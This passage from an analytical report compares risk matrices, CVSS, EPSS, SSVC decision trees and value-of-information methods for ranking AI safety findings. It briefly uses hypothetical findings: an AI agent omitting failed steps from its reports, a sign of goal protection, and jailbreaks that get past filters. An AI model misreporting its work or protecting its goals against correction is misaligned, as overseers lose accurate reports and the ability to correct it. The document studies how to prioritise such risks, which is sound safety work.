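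Such correlations are common, partly because organisations work hardest to prevent the most serious accidents. Vatanpour and colleagues tested Cox's concern on 12 infections that patients can catch from blood transfusions. They took frequencies from Canadian data for 1987 to 1996, mostly on blood donors, and rated severity on a scale from 10 to 100,000. The correlation between frequency and severity was −0.81.

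The matrix still put the real infections in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, for example, had a medium rating and a risk value of 90, higher than that of any infection rated low. But the low category covered a thousandfold range of values, from 0.003 to 3. The researchers found a reversal only after fitting a curve to the data and generating four extra points from it. Two of these points had medium ratings and estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 had a low rating. The test is limited evidence either way, because the severity values were judgements and the real data included no high risks.

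### Arbitrary scales in the oil industry

In *The Risk of Using Risk Matrices*, Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel looked for these faults in published work. They searched an oil industry database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They kept the papers published since 2000 that recommended matrices as best practice and demonstrated one. Removing repeated examples left 30, all of which broke at least one of Cox's rules. In eight of them, a risk could be rated yellow even though its expected loss was larger than that of the risks rated red. Definitions also varied. One paper used "frequent" for anything that happens more than once a year, and another used it for anything that happens more than once in ten years.

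Their main example concerns three things that can go wrong when a well loses drilling fluid. The original matrix has six bands on each axis. Most of the papers give the worst band the highest number, but five give it a 1, so in those five the lowest product has the highest priority.

| Outcome | Likelihood | Typical loss ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) | Score if 6 is worst | Score if 1 is worst |
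|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Severe fluid losses | 40% | 3 | 1.2 | 20 (first) | 6 (second) |
| Well-control problem | 10% | 12.5 | 1.25 | 15 (second) | 8 (third) |
| Blowout | 5% | 50 | 2.5 | 12 (third) | 5 (first) |

On the more common scale, the risks rank in exactly the reverse order of their expected loss. Renumbering the bands moves the blowout from last place to first, although the drilling risks are the same. The same renumbering would reorder the invented findings as C, E, A, B, D and put eight of the ten pairs in the wrong order.

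Thomas and colleagues also varied the width of the bands. They kept the lowest likelihood band at 1% or less and set each later limit at a fixed multiple of the one before. With a multiple of 2 (limits of 1%, 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%), the well-control problem ranks first with a score of 25, and the other two outcomes tie on 24. They ran the test on each axis with each way of numbering, and the ranking changed with the multiple in three of the four versions.

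They found weaker evidence that people avoid the ends of a scale. In the six papers with enough data, 83% of the likelihood scores and 52% of the severity scores fell in the central categories. Three of the five categories on a five-point scale count as central, so an even spread would put 60% of scores there, and only the likelihood scores suggest that people avoid the ends.

The scores also don't show how far apart risks are. In the drilling matrix, moving from severity band 3 to band 4 raises the typical loss by 380%, from $625,000 to $3 million, but raises the score by only 33%. Thomas and colleagues call the ratio of these increases the lie factor, which is 11.4 here. For one paper, it averaged 96 on the severity axis and 5,935 on the likelihood axis.

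They conclude that companies should stop using matrices for any important decision. They knew of no published study showing that matrices improve decisions, but they did not compare the decisions of companies with and without them. Their review shows that common matrices give arbitrary rankings. How much damage this does depends on how closely companies follow the rankings.

### How people read matrices

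A large lie factor would do little harm if readers understood that each step on the scale was a large multiple of the one before. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested whether readers understand this, in two randomised online experiments with samples that matched the British population by age and sex. The researchers modelled their matrices on Britain's National Risk Register, which has five likelihood bands, each covering likelihoods five times those of the band below.

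All participants read about hypothetical floods. Eighteen questions required them to compare risks, for example by judging which of two measures had reduced a risk's likelihood more. Easier questions tested whether they could read the information at all.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,426 participants to a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew larger towards the top right, or a short text. The average scores on the comparison questions were, in that order, 7.60, 7.20, 7.75 and 7.21 out of 18. Only the matrix with growing cells did significantly better than the text, and the difference was small. All four groups did well on the easier questions, with averages between 6.48 and 6.82 out of 8.

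The second experiment had 1,273 new participants and compared 12 combinations of format, labels and key. Some participants saw bands labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and others saw bands labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told everyone that each level was five times greater than the previous one. Participants who saw the 1 to 5 labels averaged 7.61 out of 18, compared with 10.39 for those who saw the 1 to 625 labels. Most of this advantage remained when the researchers left out questions that participants could answer by reading the 1 to 625 labels directly. Explaining each band on the axes instead of in a separate key made no overall difference.

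Changing the labels is therefore an easy improvement, but even with the better labels, people answered only 58% of the comparison questions correctly. The participants were members of the public who saw one or two risks at a time, so the scores do not show how well professional evaluators would compare dozens of findings. Few participants had used a matrix before. The first experiment found no effect of format among those who had, but that group may have been too small to reveal one.

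### What matrices are good for

Talbot (2018), a practitioner, defends matrices partly because they produce timely results in a workshop, keep participants on track and present complicated risks in a compact picture. Talbot finds the discussion sometimes more useful than the rating. To place the biology result on a matrix, a group must ask who might misuse the model, what else that person would need and how many people could die. If one member chooses harm band 2 and another band 5, they are probably imagining different events, and they can find this out in minutes.

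Critics reply that a group can have this discussion without a matrix. Wolters Kluwer, a publishing and software company, recommends that people stop debating whether a probability is a 3 or a 4 and spend the time mapping possible accidents and checking that the most important controls work. For the biology result, that would mean testing the model's safeguards instead of debating which cell of the matrix the result belongs in.

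Talbot also objects that critics study poorly defined matrices in isolation from their inputs, which gives an incomplete picture, just as a laboratory study of a drug's lethal dose does not show how people use the drug. An experienced drilling team would probably notice a blowout in third place and move it up. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Cox's theorem as proof that matrices lead to bad decisions. However, better inputs would not have corrected the drilling scores, because the likelihoods and losses were already specific and the error came from multiplying the band numbers. A team that saw the ranking was wrong would be relying on knowledge that the matrix left out.

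The Ministry of Defence recommends matrices for more limited purposes. Early in a project, analysts can use a matrix to sift safety issues roughly and concentrate on the most significant. Later, it can determine which level of management must review each issue, so that senior managers aren't overwhelmed by minor ones. A single matrix can cover injuries, environmental damage and financial losses if the designer can express them all in common units. The ministry warns against using a matrix as the only technique for complex or high-consequence issues, or for checking whether a system meets a numerical safety target.

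It also describes how people can distort the result. Experts who know the matrix may, consciously or not, choose estimates that keep a risk below the level that interests managers. Analysts can also split one issue into several smaller ones. Suppose the developer listed the cyber jailbreak as ten separate techniques, each with a 5% chance of causing $20 million of harm. The total expected loss would still be $10 million, but the matrix would show ten findings with a score of 6 instead of one with a score of 12.

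Vatanpour and colleagues confirm Cox's concern but would still use matrices to inform decisions, as long as the ratings alone don't determine them. Thomas and colleagues concede in a footnote that a matrix may be better than nothing, because any method that gets people talking about risks will help. For AI findings, a developer could reasonably use a matrix to set aside those with both low likelihood and low harm, and send every finding in the top two harm bands for closer analysis whatever its score. B and E would then get closer analysis despite scoring only 8 and 5.

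### Logarithmic bands

Designers can improve a matrix by making each band a fixed multiple of the one below it. The invented matrix already has tenfold harm bands, but its likelihood scale has three bands above 10% and only one below 1%. Tenfold likelihood bands would have limits at 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 10%. One step up on either axis would then mean a tenfold increase in risk, so the developer should add the band numbers instead of multiplying them. An international shipping guideline that the Ministry of Defence cites works this way, and its sums represent the logarithm of the risk.

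If the developer uses these bands and adds the scores, A, B, D and E all get 8 and C gets 7. No pair is in the wrong order any more, but six of the ten pairs are ties. E ties with B, although E's expected loss is $2 million and B's is $16 million. E's likelihood of 0.1% is also exactly on the boundary between two bands. If the developer put it in the lower band, E would get 7 and tie with C.

Logarithmic bands do not help much if the developer still multiplies the ratings. Krisper describes a car that leaks half a litre of oil every week and a plane that leaks 100 litres every six months. Each volume band is ten times the one below it, and the frequency bands are roughly logarithmic, running from yearly to daily. Multiplying the ratings gives 6 for the car and 4 for the plane, although the car loses about 26 litres a year and the plane loses 200. Adding them gives 5 for both.

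Tenfold bands on both axes remove the largest reversals. Within one cell, the likelihood and the harm can each vary by a factor of 10, so the expected loss can vary by a factor of 100. If one finding's added score is at least two points higher than another's, its expected loss must be larger, unless either finding is in an open-ended band. If the lead is only one point, the lower-scoring finding could have an expected loss almost ten times larger. Threefold bands would reduce the variation within a cell to a factor of 9, but the matrix would need about twice as many bands, and experts might be unable to tell a 2% risk from a 6% one.

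Other faults remain no matter how the designer spaces the bands. A tiny change in an estimate can move a finding across a boundary, assessors can disagree about which of several possible outcomes to rate, and analysts can split one finding into ten. The scores also leave out the cost and effectiveness of the available safeguards, which is why Cox concluded that nobody can allocate money well from a matrix's categories alone. A developer who can place a finding in tenfold bands already has rough figures for its likelihood and harm, and could multiply those instead.

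## Severity scores and decision trees in software security

Software security has long experience in ranking large numbers of dissimilar flaws. By June 2026, the public list of known software flaws had more than 318,000 entries, each with a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. Security teams also record which flaws attackers later use, so researchers can check a ranking against those records.

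### How CVSS turns answers into a score

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), managed by the American non-profit FIRST, gives each flaw a score from 0 to 10. Version 3.1, which many published scores still use, bases the score on eight questions. Four concern the attack: where the attacker must be, how difficult the conditions are, what access the attacker needs beforehand, and whether a victim must do something, such as click a link. Three concern damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The last, called scope, is whether the damage spreads beyond the component that contains the flaw.

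The rater chooses a category for each answer, and the system replaces it with a fixed number. As Sophos' *Prioritizing patching* explains, the formula then produces separate sub-scores for impact and exploitability. If the damage stays within one component, they are:

exploitability = 8.22 × position × complexity × access × victim's action

impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − *C*) × (1 − *I*) × (1 − *A*)]

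*C*, *I* and *A* stand for the three kinds of damage, each worth 0.56 if high, 0.22 if low and 0 if absent. The score is the sum of the two parts, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10.

A flaw that lets anyone on the internet easily take over a server, without an account or a victim's help, has an exploitability of about 3.9, an impact of about 5.9, and a score of 9.8. If a victim must first click a link, one factor falls from 0.85 to 0.62, and the score falls to 8.8. This moves the flaw from the critical band (9.0 and above) to the high band (7.0 to 8.9).

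A CVSS score is calculated from categories, although its decimals make it look like a measurement. *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz et al., 2023) cites earlier critics who found neither evidence nor theory to justify the formula. The scores are therefore only ordinal.

Version 4.0, which FIRST released in 2023, dropped the scope question and has raters judge damage to the vulnerable system separately from damage to other systems. It also split attack complexity into two questions, as Kaspersky's *All about CVSS* describes, and distinguished passive from active involvement by the victim. A lookup table replaced the old formula. Code that Debian distributes for version 4.0 first sorts the answers into six classes, and the combination of classes determines which table entry the score comes from.

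FIRST also renamed the scores to show their inputs. CVSS-B uses only the base questions, while CVSS-BTE also uses threat information, such as whether attackers already have working code, and details of the user's environment. If any of this added information is missing, the calculation uses worst-case values, according to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* specification.

FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) says that the base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. A flaw gets the same base score on a hospital's main server as on a disconnected test machine, and the same score whether attackers use it daily or never. Severity here includes how easy the attack is as well as the size of the harm, but not the probability that anyone will attempt it. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, considers CVSS-BTE, which adds threat and environmental metrics to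 the base metrics, much closer to a measure of risk.

Many users disregard the warning. In the survey by Wunder and colleagues, 59% of CVSS users said they used it to set priorities, but only 55% used the optional scores that adjust for threats and local conditions.

### How far raters disagree

The same survey tested whether people who use CVSS at work give the same answers about the same flaw. In the winter of 2020–21, Wunder and colleagues recruited 196 users with an average of 6.5 years' experience with CVSS. Each rated four flaws from one of two sets. The researchers focused on three questions in version 3.1 that experts had said often caused arguments.

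For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% of participants said the attack came over the network, and 30% said it was local. Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page, where it would run in each visitor's browser. Under FIRST's guidance, visiting the page counts as an action by the victim, but only 58% of participants counted it. Agreement on this question was 0.02, on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. On scope, participants split about 60 to 40 for all five flaws examined, and agreement never reached 0.1. One participant compared asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

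These disagreements can change a flaw's priority. A typical web-page flaw, with low damage to confidentiality and integrity and none to availability, scores from 5.4 (medium) to 7.2 (high), depending on the answers about scope and the victim's action.

Nine months later, 59 of the participants again rated two of the flaws they had rated before, mixed with two that were new to them. Of the 59, 68% put at least one of the repeated flaws in a different severity band. Across all 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

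Neither experience nor attending one of FIRST's courses made a measurable difference to correctness, although very few participants had attended a course. Those who consulted the official documents while rating did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Personal factors together explained only 12% of the variation in correctness, so Wunder and colleagues attributed the errors more to the questions than to the raters. Some raters also chose answers to reach a score they already had in mind. One described choosing "physical" for the attacker's position, although it was wrong, because it produced the low score that the flaw seemed to deserve.

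The researchers deliberately chose disputed questions, so the study probably overstates disagreement across CVSS as a whole. Colleagues also check many scores in ordinary work. Version 4.0 has since removed scope, the question with the least agreement. Raters must still judge the victim's part in an attack, but they now choose from three answers instead of two.

### Estimating the chance of exploitation

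The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. According to the SANS Internet Storm Center, a machine-learning model recalculates the estimates daily from about 1,400 inputs, including databases of attack code and threat reports. Unlike CVSS scores, these probabilities can be compared as ratios. If the model is well calibrated, attackers will exploit flaws rated 10% twice as often as flaws rated 5%. But the probability refers to exploitation anywhere in the world, not in one company's network, and EPSS doesn't estimate the harm that would follow.

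The designers of EPSS compare strategies for fixing flaws by coverage and efficiency. Coverage is the share of exploited flaws that a strategy would fix, and efficiency is the share of its fixes that go to flaws attackers exploit. *Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (2019) used both measures in the first comparison of EPSS with CVSS.

*Introducing EPSS v4*, by Empirical Security, the company that trains the model, compares CVSS and EPSS on about 239,000 flaws. Fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have meant fixing about half of all flaws, and 6% of those fixed would have been exploited ones. Using EPSS would have covered roughly the same share of exploited flaws with about an eighth of the effort. Version 5 replaced version 4 on 15 June 2026. It scores 0.633 for ranking exploited flaws above others, compared with 0.514 for version 4, according to Empirical Security's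 *EPSS V5 Is Here*. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1.

In an independent comparison, EPSS had a smaller and less consistent advantage. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, reconstructed the scores each new flaw had 30 days after publication, using version 4 of EPSS. They assumed a team could examine only 5% of the flaws, then counted how many of the selected flaws entered the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue in the following 180 days. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps this catalogue of flaws that attackers have used.

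| Comparison | Strategy | Share of flaws selected | Share of exploited flaws caught | Share of effort well spent |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empirical Security, all flaws | CVSS 7 or higher | 50.7% | 74.6% | 6% |
| | EPSS v4 | 6% | about 75% | 47% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, March–December 2025 | CVSS | 5% | 12.5% (5 of 40) | 0.26% |
| | EPSS v4 | 5% | 40% (16 of 40) | 0.83% |
| Martinuz and Ceravolo, January–March 2026 | CVSS | 5% | 36.4% (4 of 11) | 0.53% |
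| | EPSS v4 | 5% | 27.3% (3 of 11) | 0.40% |

The percentages in the independent comparison are low partly because the test was harder. Martinuz and Ceravolo left out flaws already in the catalogue, so both systems had to find new cases among recent flaws. Empirical Security counted all exploitation in the following month, including attacks on flaws that attackers had used for years, which are easier to predict. Its records also cover about 12,000 exploited flaws a month, far more than CISA adds to its catalogue.

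CVSS scores are compressed into a narrow range, so the CVSS results depend heavily on chance. In the 2025 comparison, 3,743 flaws shared the score of 9.8, and the team had room for only 1,678 of them. Martinuz and Ceravolo gave priority to flaws published earlier. Choosing differently among the tied flaws could have caught as few as 3 exploited flaws or as many as 9, still well below the 16 that EPSS caught. For early 2026 the range was 1 to 5, so a different tie-break could have put CVSS behind EPSS.

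Who assigned the score also matters. One flaw from December 2025 had a CVSS score of 9.9 a week after publication. By day 30, a rating of 8.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database had taken precedence, and the flaw dropped out of the top 5%. Meanwhile, its EPSS estimate had risen from 3.5% to 63.8%. CISA added it to the catalogue in March 2026.

EPSS seems the better guide to which flaws attackers will use, although 11 cases are too few to show much about 2026. Neither system replaces the other. Both comparisons count every exploited flaw equally, whether it shut down a hospital or defaced a web page, which favours EPSS because it was designed to predict exploitation. More than half of the flaws that later entered the catalogue were on neither 5% list.

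### One flaw through a decision tree

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces an action instead of a score. CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software flaws at Carnegie Mellon University, maintains it. Each kind of decision maker has a separate tree, because a company that writes a patch faces a different choice from one that installs it. The tree for installers, in CERT/CC's *Prioritizing Patch Deployment*, leads to one of four actions:

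- **Defer:** do nothing for now.
- **Scheduled:** install the patch during regular maintenance.
- **Out-of-cycle:** install it at the next opportunity, with overtime if necessary.
- **Immediate:** put all resources into the fix, and stop normal operations if necessary.

In October 2026, CISA gave US federal agencies a few days to fix flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The flaws could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Federal agencies have until Thursday to fix website security flaws*). The extent of successful attacks was unclear (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws*).

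An agency might have one of these flaws on a public server. The first question is whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and here the answer is "active". The second is how exposed the system is, and the answer is "open" because anyone on the internet can reach the server. The third is whether an attacker could reliably automate the whole attack, from finding targets to breaking in. CISA advises that the answer is probably "yes" for flaws that let outsiders run commands without logging in.

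The last question concerns the effect on people and on the agency's work. If the server supports an essential service and its failure could also cause some harm to people's safety, the impact is "high". The tree's outcome is then "immediate". Changing any one answer gives a less urgent result:

| Change | Action |
|---|---|
| Attack code is public, but there is no evidence of attacks | Out-of-cycle |
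| There is neither public attack code nor evidence of attacks | Scheduled |
| A firewall reduces exposure from "open" to "controlled" | Out-of-cycle |
| An attacker cannot automate the attack | Out-of-cycle |
| The server only hosts old press releases, so the impact is "low" | Out-of-cycle |

CISA coordinates the response across many organisations and does not control their servers, so its own decision tree leaves out each server's exposure. The tree in CISA (2022) covers exploitation, automation, the attacker's control over the software, and the effect on essential services and public well-being. The resulting actions range from "track" (watch for new information) to "act" (involve the organisation's leaders). The PHP flaw would reach "act" if the software supported essential work at two or more agencies.

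American policy has moved in this direction. In June 2026, CISA (2026) ordered federal civilian agencies to prioritize flaws by whether the affected system is exposed, whether attackers are known to have exploited the flaw, whether the attack can be automated, and how much control it gives the attacker. If a flaw is at the worst level on all four, agencies must fix it within three days and check for intruders. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity* reports that the order also ended the requirement to use CVSS for setting priorities.

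### Ordinal judgements in the branches

SSVC avoids the arithmetic that causes trouble in CVSS and risk matrices. CERT/CC's table lists an action for each of the 72 combinations of answers such as "active" and "open", so an organisation that disagrees with an action can change it. Changing actions in this way, which CERT/CC recommends, makes the outcomes openly a matter of policy.

But the answers are still ordered categories, and the tree can put a smaller risk first. Suppose one flaw has a 1% chance of causing $500 million of harm before the next regular maintenance. Nobody has exploited it, an attacker could not automate the attack, and its impact is "very high". The tree's outcome is "scheduled", even if the server is open to the internet. A second flaw has a 90% chance of causing $1 million of harm in the same period. Attackers are using it automatically against a partly protected server,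 and its impact is "low", so the outcome is "out-of-cycle". The expected loss from waiting is $5 million for the first flaw and $0.9 million for the second, yet the second gets the faster response.

Decision trees also leave ties. In the installers' tree, 42 of the 72 combinations lead to "scheduled", so a team with 200 such flaws must find another way to order them. CISA's tree even contains a small matrix that combines effects on essential services with effects on public well-being. Its worst category for public well-being includes both an accident that kills several people and the collapse of a financial system.

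Some answers are also guesses, because CISA doesn't allow "unknown" and chooses the most reasonable assumption instead. Garrity's *Helping Federal Agencies Meet CISA's Accelerated Remediation Timelines* reports that CISA had published SSVC answers for only 45.8% of flaws by June 2026, which left agencies to judge the rest. Garrity works for VulnCheck, a company that sells such answers.

A decision tree makes it easy to see when an unknown answer could change the action. For the PHP flaw, "immediate" depends on whether an attacker can automate the attack, so an agency that is unsure has a reason to find out. If nobody had exploited the flaw and no attack code were public, the action would be "scheduled" either way, and the agency could skip the investigation. A CVSS score cannot show this because it doesn't specify an action.

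CISA's tree leaves out the burden of the fix. Its guide describes how to record whether a patch exists and how disruptive it would be, but these answers don't change the priority, even though an action threshold depends on them. A ten-minute update can therefore get the same priority as a fix that takes a payment system offline for a week.

### Three ratings multiplied: the risk priority number

Engineers faced a similar problem in failure mode and effects analysis, a method of listing the ways a product or process can fail. For decades they rated each failure from 1 to 10 on its severity, how often its cause occurs, and how hard it is to detect in time. They multiplied the ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. Unlike an ordinary matrix, this number accounts for detection, which matters because a frequent fault does little harm if a factory test always catches it.

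The product has the same faults as the ordinal ratings it is calculated from. Only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur, and very different failures can get the same one. For example, a brake fault rated 9 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection gets 72, and so does an irritating rattle rated 3, 8 and 3.

In 2019 the American and German car industry associations, AIAG and VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the risk priority number with action-priority tables. They objected mainly that multiplying the three ratings gives them equal weight, so a dangerous failure can get a low number if its occurrence or detection rating is low. The tables give most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection, and assign a high, medium or low priority. The brake fault gets a high priority and the rattle gets a low one. When the priority is high, the team must either improve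 the design or its controls, or record why the existing controls are enough.

The tables still have sharp boundaries. If the engineers changed the brake fault's occurrence rating from 4 to 3, its priority would fall from high to low.

### What AI evaluators cannot borrow

EPSS works because attackers exploit thousands of software flaws every month and defenders record many of the attacks. A model can learn from those records, and researchers can check its predictions within weeks. AI developers have no comparable record of harm from jailbreaks or biological misuse. An evaluator can still estimate the probability of harm within a fixed period, as EPSS does for exploitation, but would have to rely on judgement.

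The emphasis on known exploitation could also mislead when applied to AI findings. It suits software because most flaws are never exploited, and other organisations can learn from an early attack on one. The installers' tree would usually assign finding B, the ambiguous biology result, to regular maintenance if there were "no evidence of exploitation", but the first evidence might be a disaster.

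Software flaws also often have a definite remedy. A patch removes a particular defect from particular versions, and an administrator can check whether a server has been patched. However, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026) points out that CISA's guidance does not cover flaws without a patch. Many AI findings have no equivalent of a patch. A filter may block one wording of a jailbreak and miss another, and retraining may reduce an agent's dishonesty without eliminating it. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* discusses jailbreak scores modelled on CVSS, but such scores cannot provide a remedy.

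Leaving the cost of a fix out of a ranking also does less damage when most fixes are routine updates than when whether to act depends on the cost, as with finding B.

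## Calculating what further study is worth

Given the figures in the invented case, the developer should not spend $25 million on a safeguard against finding B, the ambiguous biology result. But going without it carries a 2% chance of $800 million in harm, and a good study might reveal the danger in time. The value of information is how much better a decision maker can expect to do by learning something before choosing.

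Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer of Harvard Business School developed the main calculations in their book *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). In "Information Value Theory" (1966), the engineer Ronald Howard argued that probabilities alone cannot show how much an uncertainty matters, because that also depends on the consequences. In his example, a company must bid for a contract without knowing its own costs or the lowest rival bid. Learning the rival bid would be worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, although the range of possible bids is only twice as wide as the range of possible costs.

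### Perfect information

The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the expected gain from learning the truth before deciding. If *a* stands for an action and *θ* for the unknown truth, the formula is

EVPI = minₐ E[loss(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ loss(*a*, *θ*)]

Here E means the average over all possible truths, weighted by their probabilities, and minₐ means the smallest value any action can achieve. The first term is the expected loss of someone who must choose now. The second is the expected loss of someone who learns the truth and then picks the best action. Health economists usually count benefits instead of losses, so *Using value of information methods to determine the optimal sample size* gives the formula with maxima and the two terms reversed. It treats a positive EVPI as a necessary condition for a new trial, since no study can be worth more than learning the truth.

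For each of the five invented findings, a developer with perfect information would know whether the harm will occur if nobody intervenes. As before, *p* is the likelihood of the harm, *H* is its size and *S* is the cost of a safeguard that removes it.

1. Without the information, the developer either pays *S* or accepts an expected loss of *pH*. It chooses the smaller, min(*S*, *pH*).
2. With the information, the developer pays *S* if the harm is coming, since *S* is smaller than *H* for all five findings. Otherwise it pays nothing. The harm is coming with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *pS*.
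3. The difference is EVPI = min(*S*, *pH*) − *pS*.

For B, this is min(25, 16) − 0.02 × 25 = 16 − 0.5, or $15.5 million.

| Finding | Expected loss without information ($ million) | With perfect information ($ million) | EVPI ($ million) | Expected gain from acting now ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Cyber jailbreak | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| B. Ambiguous biological uplift | 16 | 0.5 | 15.5 | −9 |
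| C. Small factual errors | 0.5 | 0.475 | 0.025 | 1.4 |
| D. Omitted failed steps | 8 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 1 |
| E. Sign of goal protection | 2 | 0.04 | 1.96 | −38 |

Information is useful for different reasons in different rows. Without it, the developer would do nothing about B and E, so learning the truth could help it avoid a disaster. The developer would buy the safeguards against A, C and D anyway, so learning the truth could only save it from buying one unnecessarily. A has such a low EVPI because, although there is an even chance that the jailbreak will do no harm, finding this out would save only $2 million.

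EVPI cannot exceed the cost of the safeguard, and it is highest when the likelihood equals the action threshold. D is the closest to its threshold (30% against 26.7%), but B has a higher EVPI because more money is at stake.

Ranking the findings by the gain from acting gives the order A, C, D, B, E, and ranking them by EVPI gives B, D, E, A, C. The developer should fix A and look for a way to study B. With only the first list, it would probably never study B, and with only the second, it would leave the jailbreak near the bottom even though fixing it would gain $8 million. D ranks fairly high on both lists. Its safeguard is worth buying today, but the margin is so small that a good study could be worth waiting for.

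### Learning one thing at a time

No biology study can reveal whether an attack will happen. It can at best settle one of the questions on which the likelihood depends. The expected value of partial perfect information (EVPPI) is the most that research on a single uncertain quantity could be worth, as *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* explains. If *φ* is that quantity, then

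EVPPI = minₐ E[loss(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ E(loss(*a*, *θ*) | *φ*)]

In the second term, the decision maker learns *φ*, chooses the best action given that knowledge, and remains uncertain about everything else.

Suppose the 2% likelihood of harm from B combines a 10% chance that the model gives real uplift with an independent 20% chance that someone would misuse a model that did. If the developer learned that the uplift was real, its expected loss would be 0.2 × 800 = $160 million, so it would buy the $25 million safeguard. If it learned that there was no uplift, it would spend nothing. The average cost is 0.1 × 25 = $2.5 million, so the EVPPI of the uplift question is 16 − 2.5 = $13.5 million. The same calculation for the misuse question gives 16 − 0.2 × 25 = $11 million.

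These values add up to $24.5 million, far more than the $15.5 million that learning everything is worth. They overlap because the safeguard would be unnecessary if either uplift or a willing attacker were absent. In other problems, two discoveries together are worth more than the sum of their separate values, though only slightly more in Howard's bidding example. An evaluator therefore cannot value a research programme by adding up the values of its parts.

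*Prioritisation and design of clinical trials* recommends calculating EVPPI early, because it shows what a study should measure. For B, an uplift trial looks more promising than research into attackers, if the trial can be accurate enough.

### Two studies of the biology result

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the expected gain from one particular imperfect study. If *x* is the study's result, then

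EVSI = minₐ E[loss(*a*, *θ*)] − E[minₐ E(loss(*a*, *θ*) | *x*)]

The decision maker sees the result, revises the probabilities and chooses again. The second term averages the expected loss from those choices over all the results the study might produce.

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a study with a yes-or-no result. Sensitivity is the probability that it predicts the harm when the harm is coming, and specificity is the probability that it predicts no harm when none is coming. Suppose the developer can choose between a careful study of B, with 90% for both, and a quick one, with 60% for both. Suppose also that 1,000 developers are in the same position, and 20 of them would suffer the harm if they did nothing.

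| Step | Careful study (90%) | Quick study (60%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct alarms | 18 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| False alarms | 98 of 980 | 392 of 980 |
| Likelihood of harm after an alarm | 18 / 116 = 15.5% | 12 / 404 = 2.97% |
| Likelihood of harm after an all-clear | 2 / 884 = 0.23% | 8 / 596 = 1.34% |
| Best choice after an alarm | Add the safeguard | Do nothing |
| Best choice after an all-clear | Do nothing | Do nothing |
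| Expected loss per developer ($ million) | (116 × 25 + 2 × 800) / 1,000 = 4.5 | (20 × 800) / 1,000 = 16 |
| EVSI ($ million) | 16 − 4.5 = 11.5 | 16 − 16 = 0 |

With the careful study, 116 developers get an alarm and buy the safeguard. Most of them waste their money, but 18 each prevent an $800 million disaster. The quick study also provides evidence, since an alarm raises the likelihood of a disaster from 2% to almost 3%. But buying the safeguard is only justified above 3.125%, so the developer would ignore the alarm, and the study is worth nothing to this decision.

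For a developer that would otherwise do nothing, the table reduces to one line:

EVSI = *p* × sensitivity × (*H* − *S*) − (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × *S*

The first part is the saving from correct alarms, and the second is the money wasted on false ones. If the result is negative, EVSI is zero, because the developer would ignore the alarms. For B, one more percentage point of sensitivity adds $155,000, and one more point of specificity adds $245,000. Reducing false alarms is worth more because harmless cases are much more common.

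If sensitivity and specificity are equal, a study of B is worth nothing until both reach 61.25%, and each percentage point above that adds $400,000. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in 1984 that the value of information may not show diminishing returns, and *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) returns to this point. For example, if two quick studies have independent errors, two alarms together raise the likelihood of harm to 4.4%, which is above the threshold. The pair is then worth about $1.7 million, although each study alone is worth nothing. So a pilot that is worth nothing on its own can be a sensible first step if an alarm would lead to a second study.

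Returns usually diminish once a study is large. In *Cost-Effectiveness of Metoclopramide, Paracetamol, and Ceftriaxone for the Prevention of Infections*, an analysis of treatments for elderly stroke patients, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) from a new study rises with its size from €1,697 to €7,549 per person, against an expected value of perfect information (EVPI) of €8,959. A larger sample cannot raise the EVSI to the EVPI if the study leaves other quantities uncertain. *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (2025) shows that, as the sample grows, the value of sampling one quantity approaches the value of knowing that quantity perfectly.

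The same two levels of accuracy give very different results for the other findings:

| Finding | EVPI ($ million) | EVSI at 90% ($ million) | EVSI at 60% ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| B. Ambiguous biological uplift | 15.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| D. Omitted failed steps | 5.6 | 4.4 | 0.7 |
| E. Sign of goal protection | 1.96 | 0 | 0 |
| A. Cyber jailbreak | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C. Small factual errors | 0.025 | 0 | 0 |

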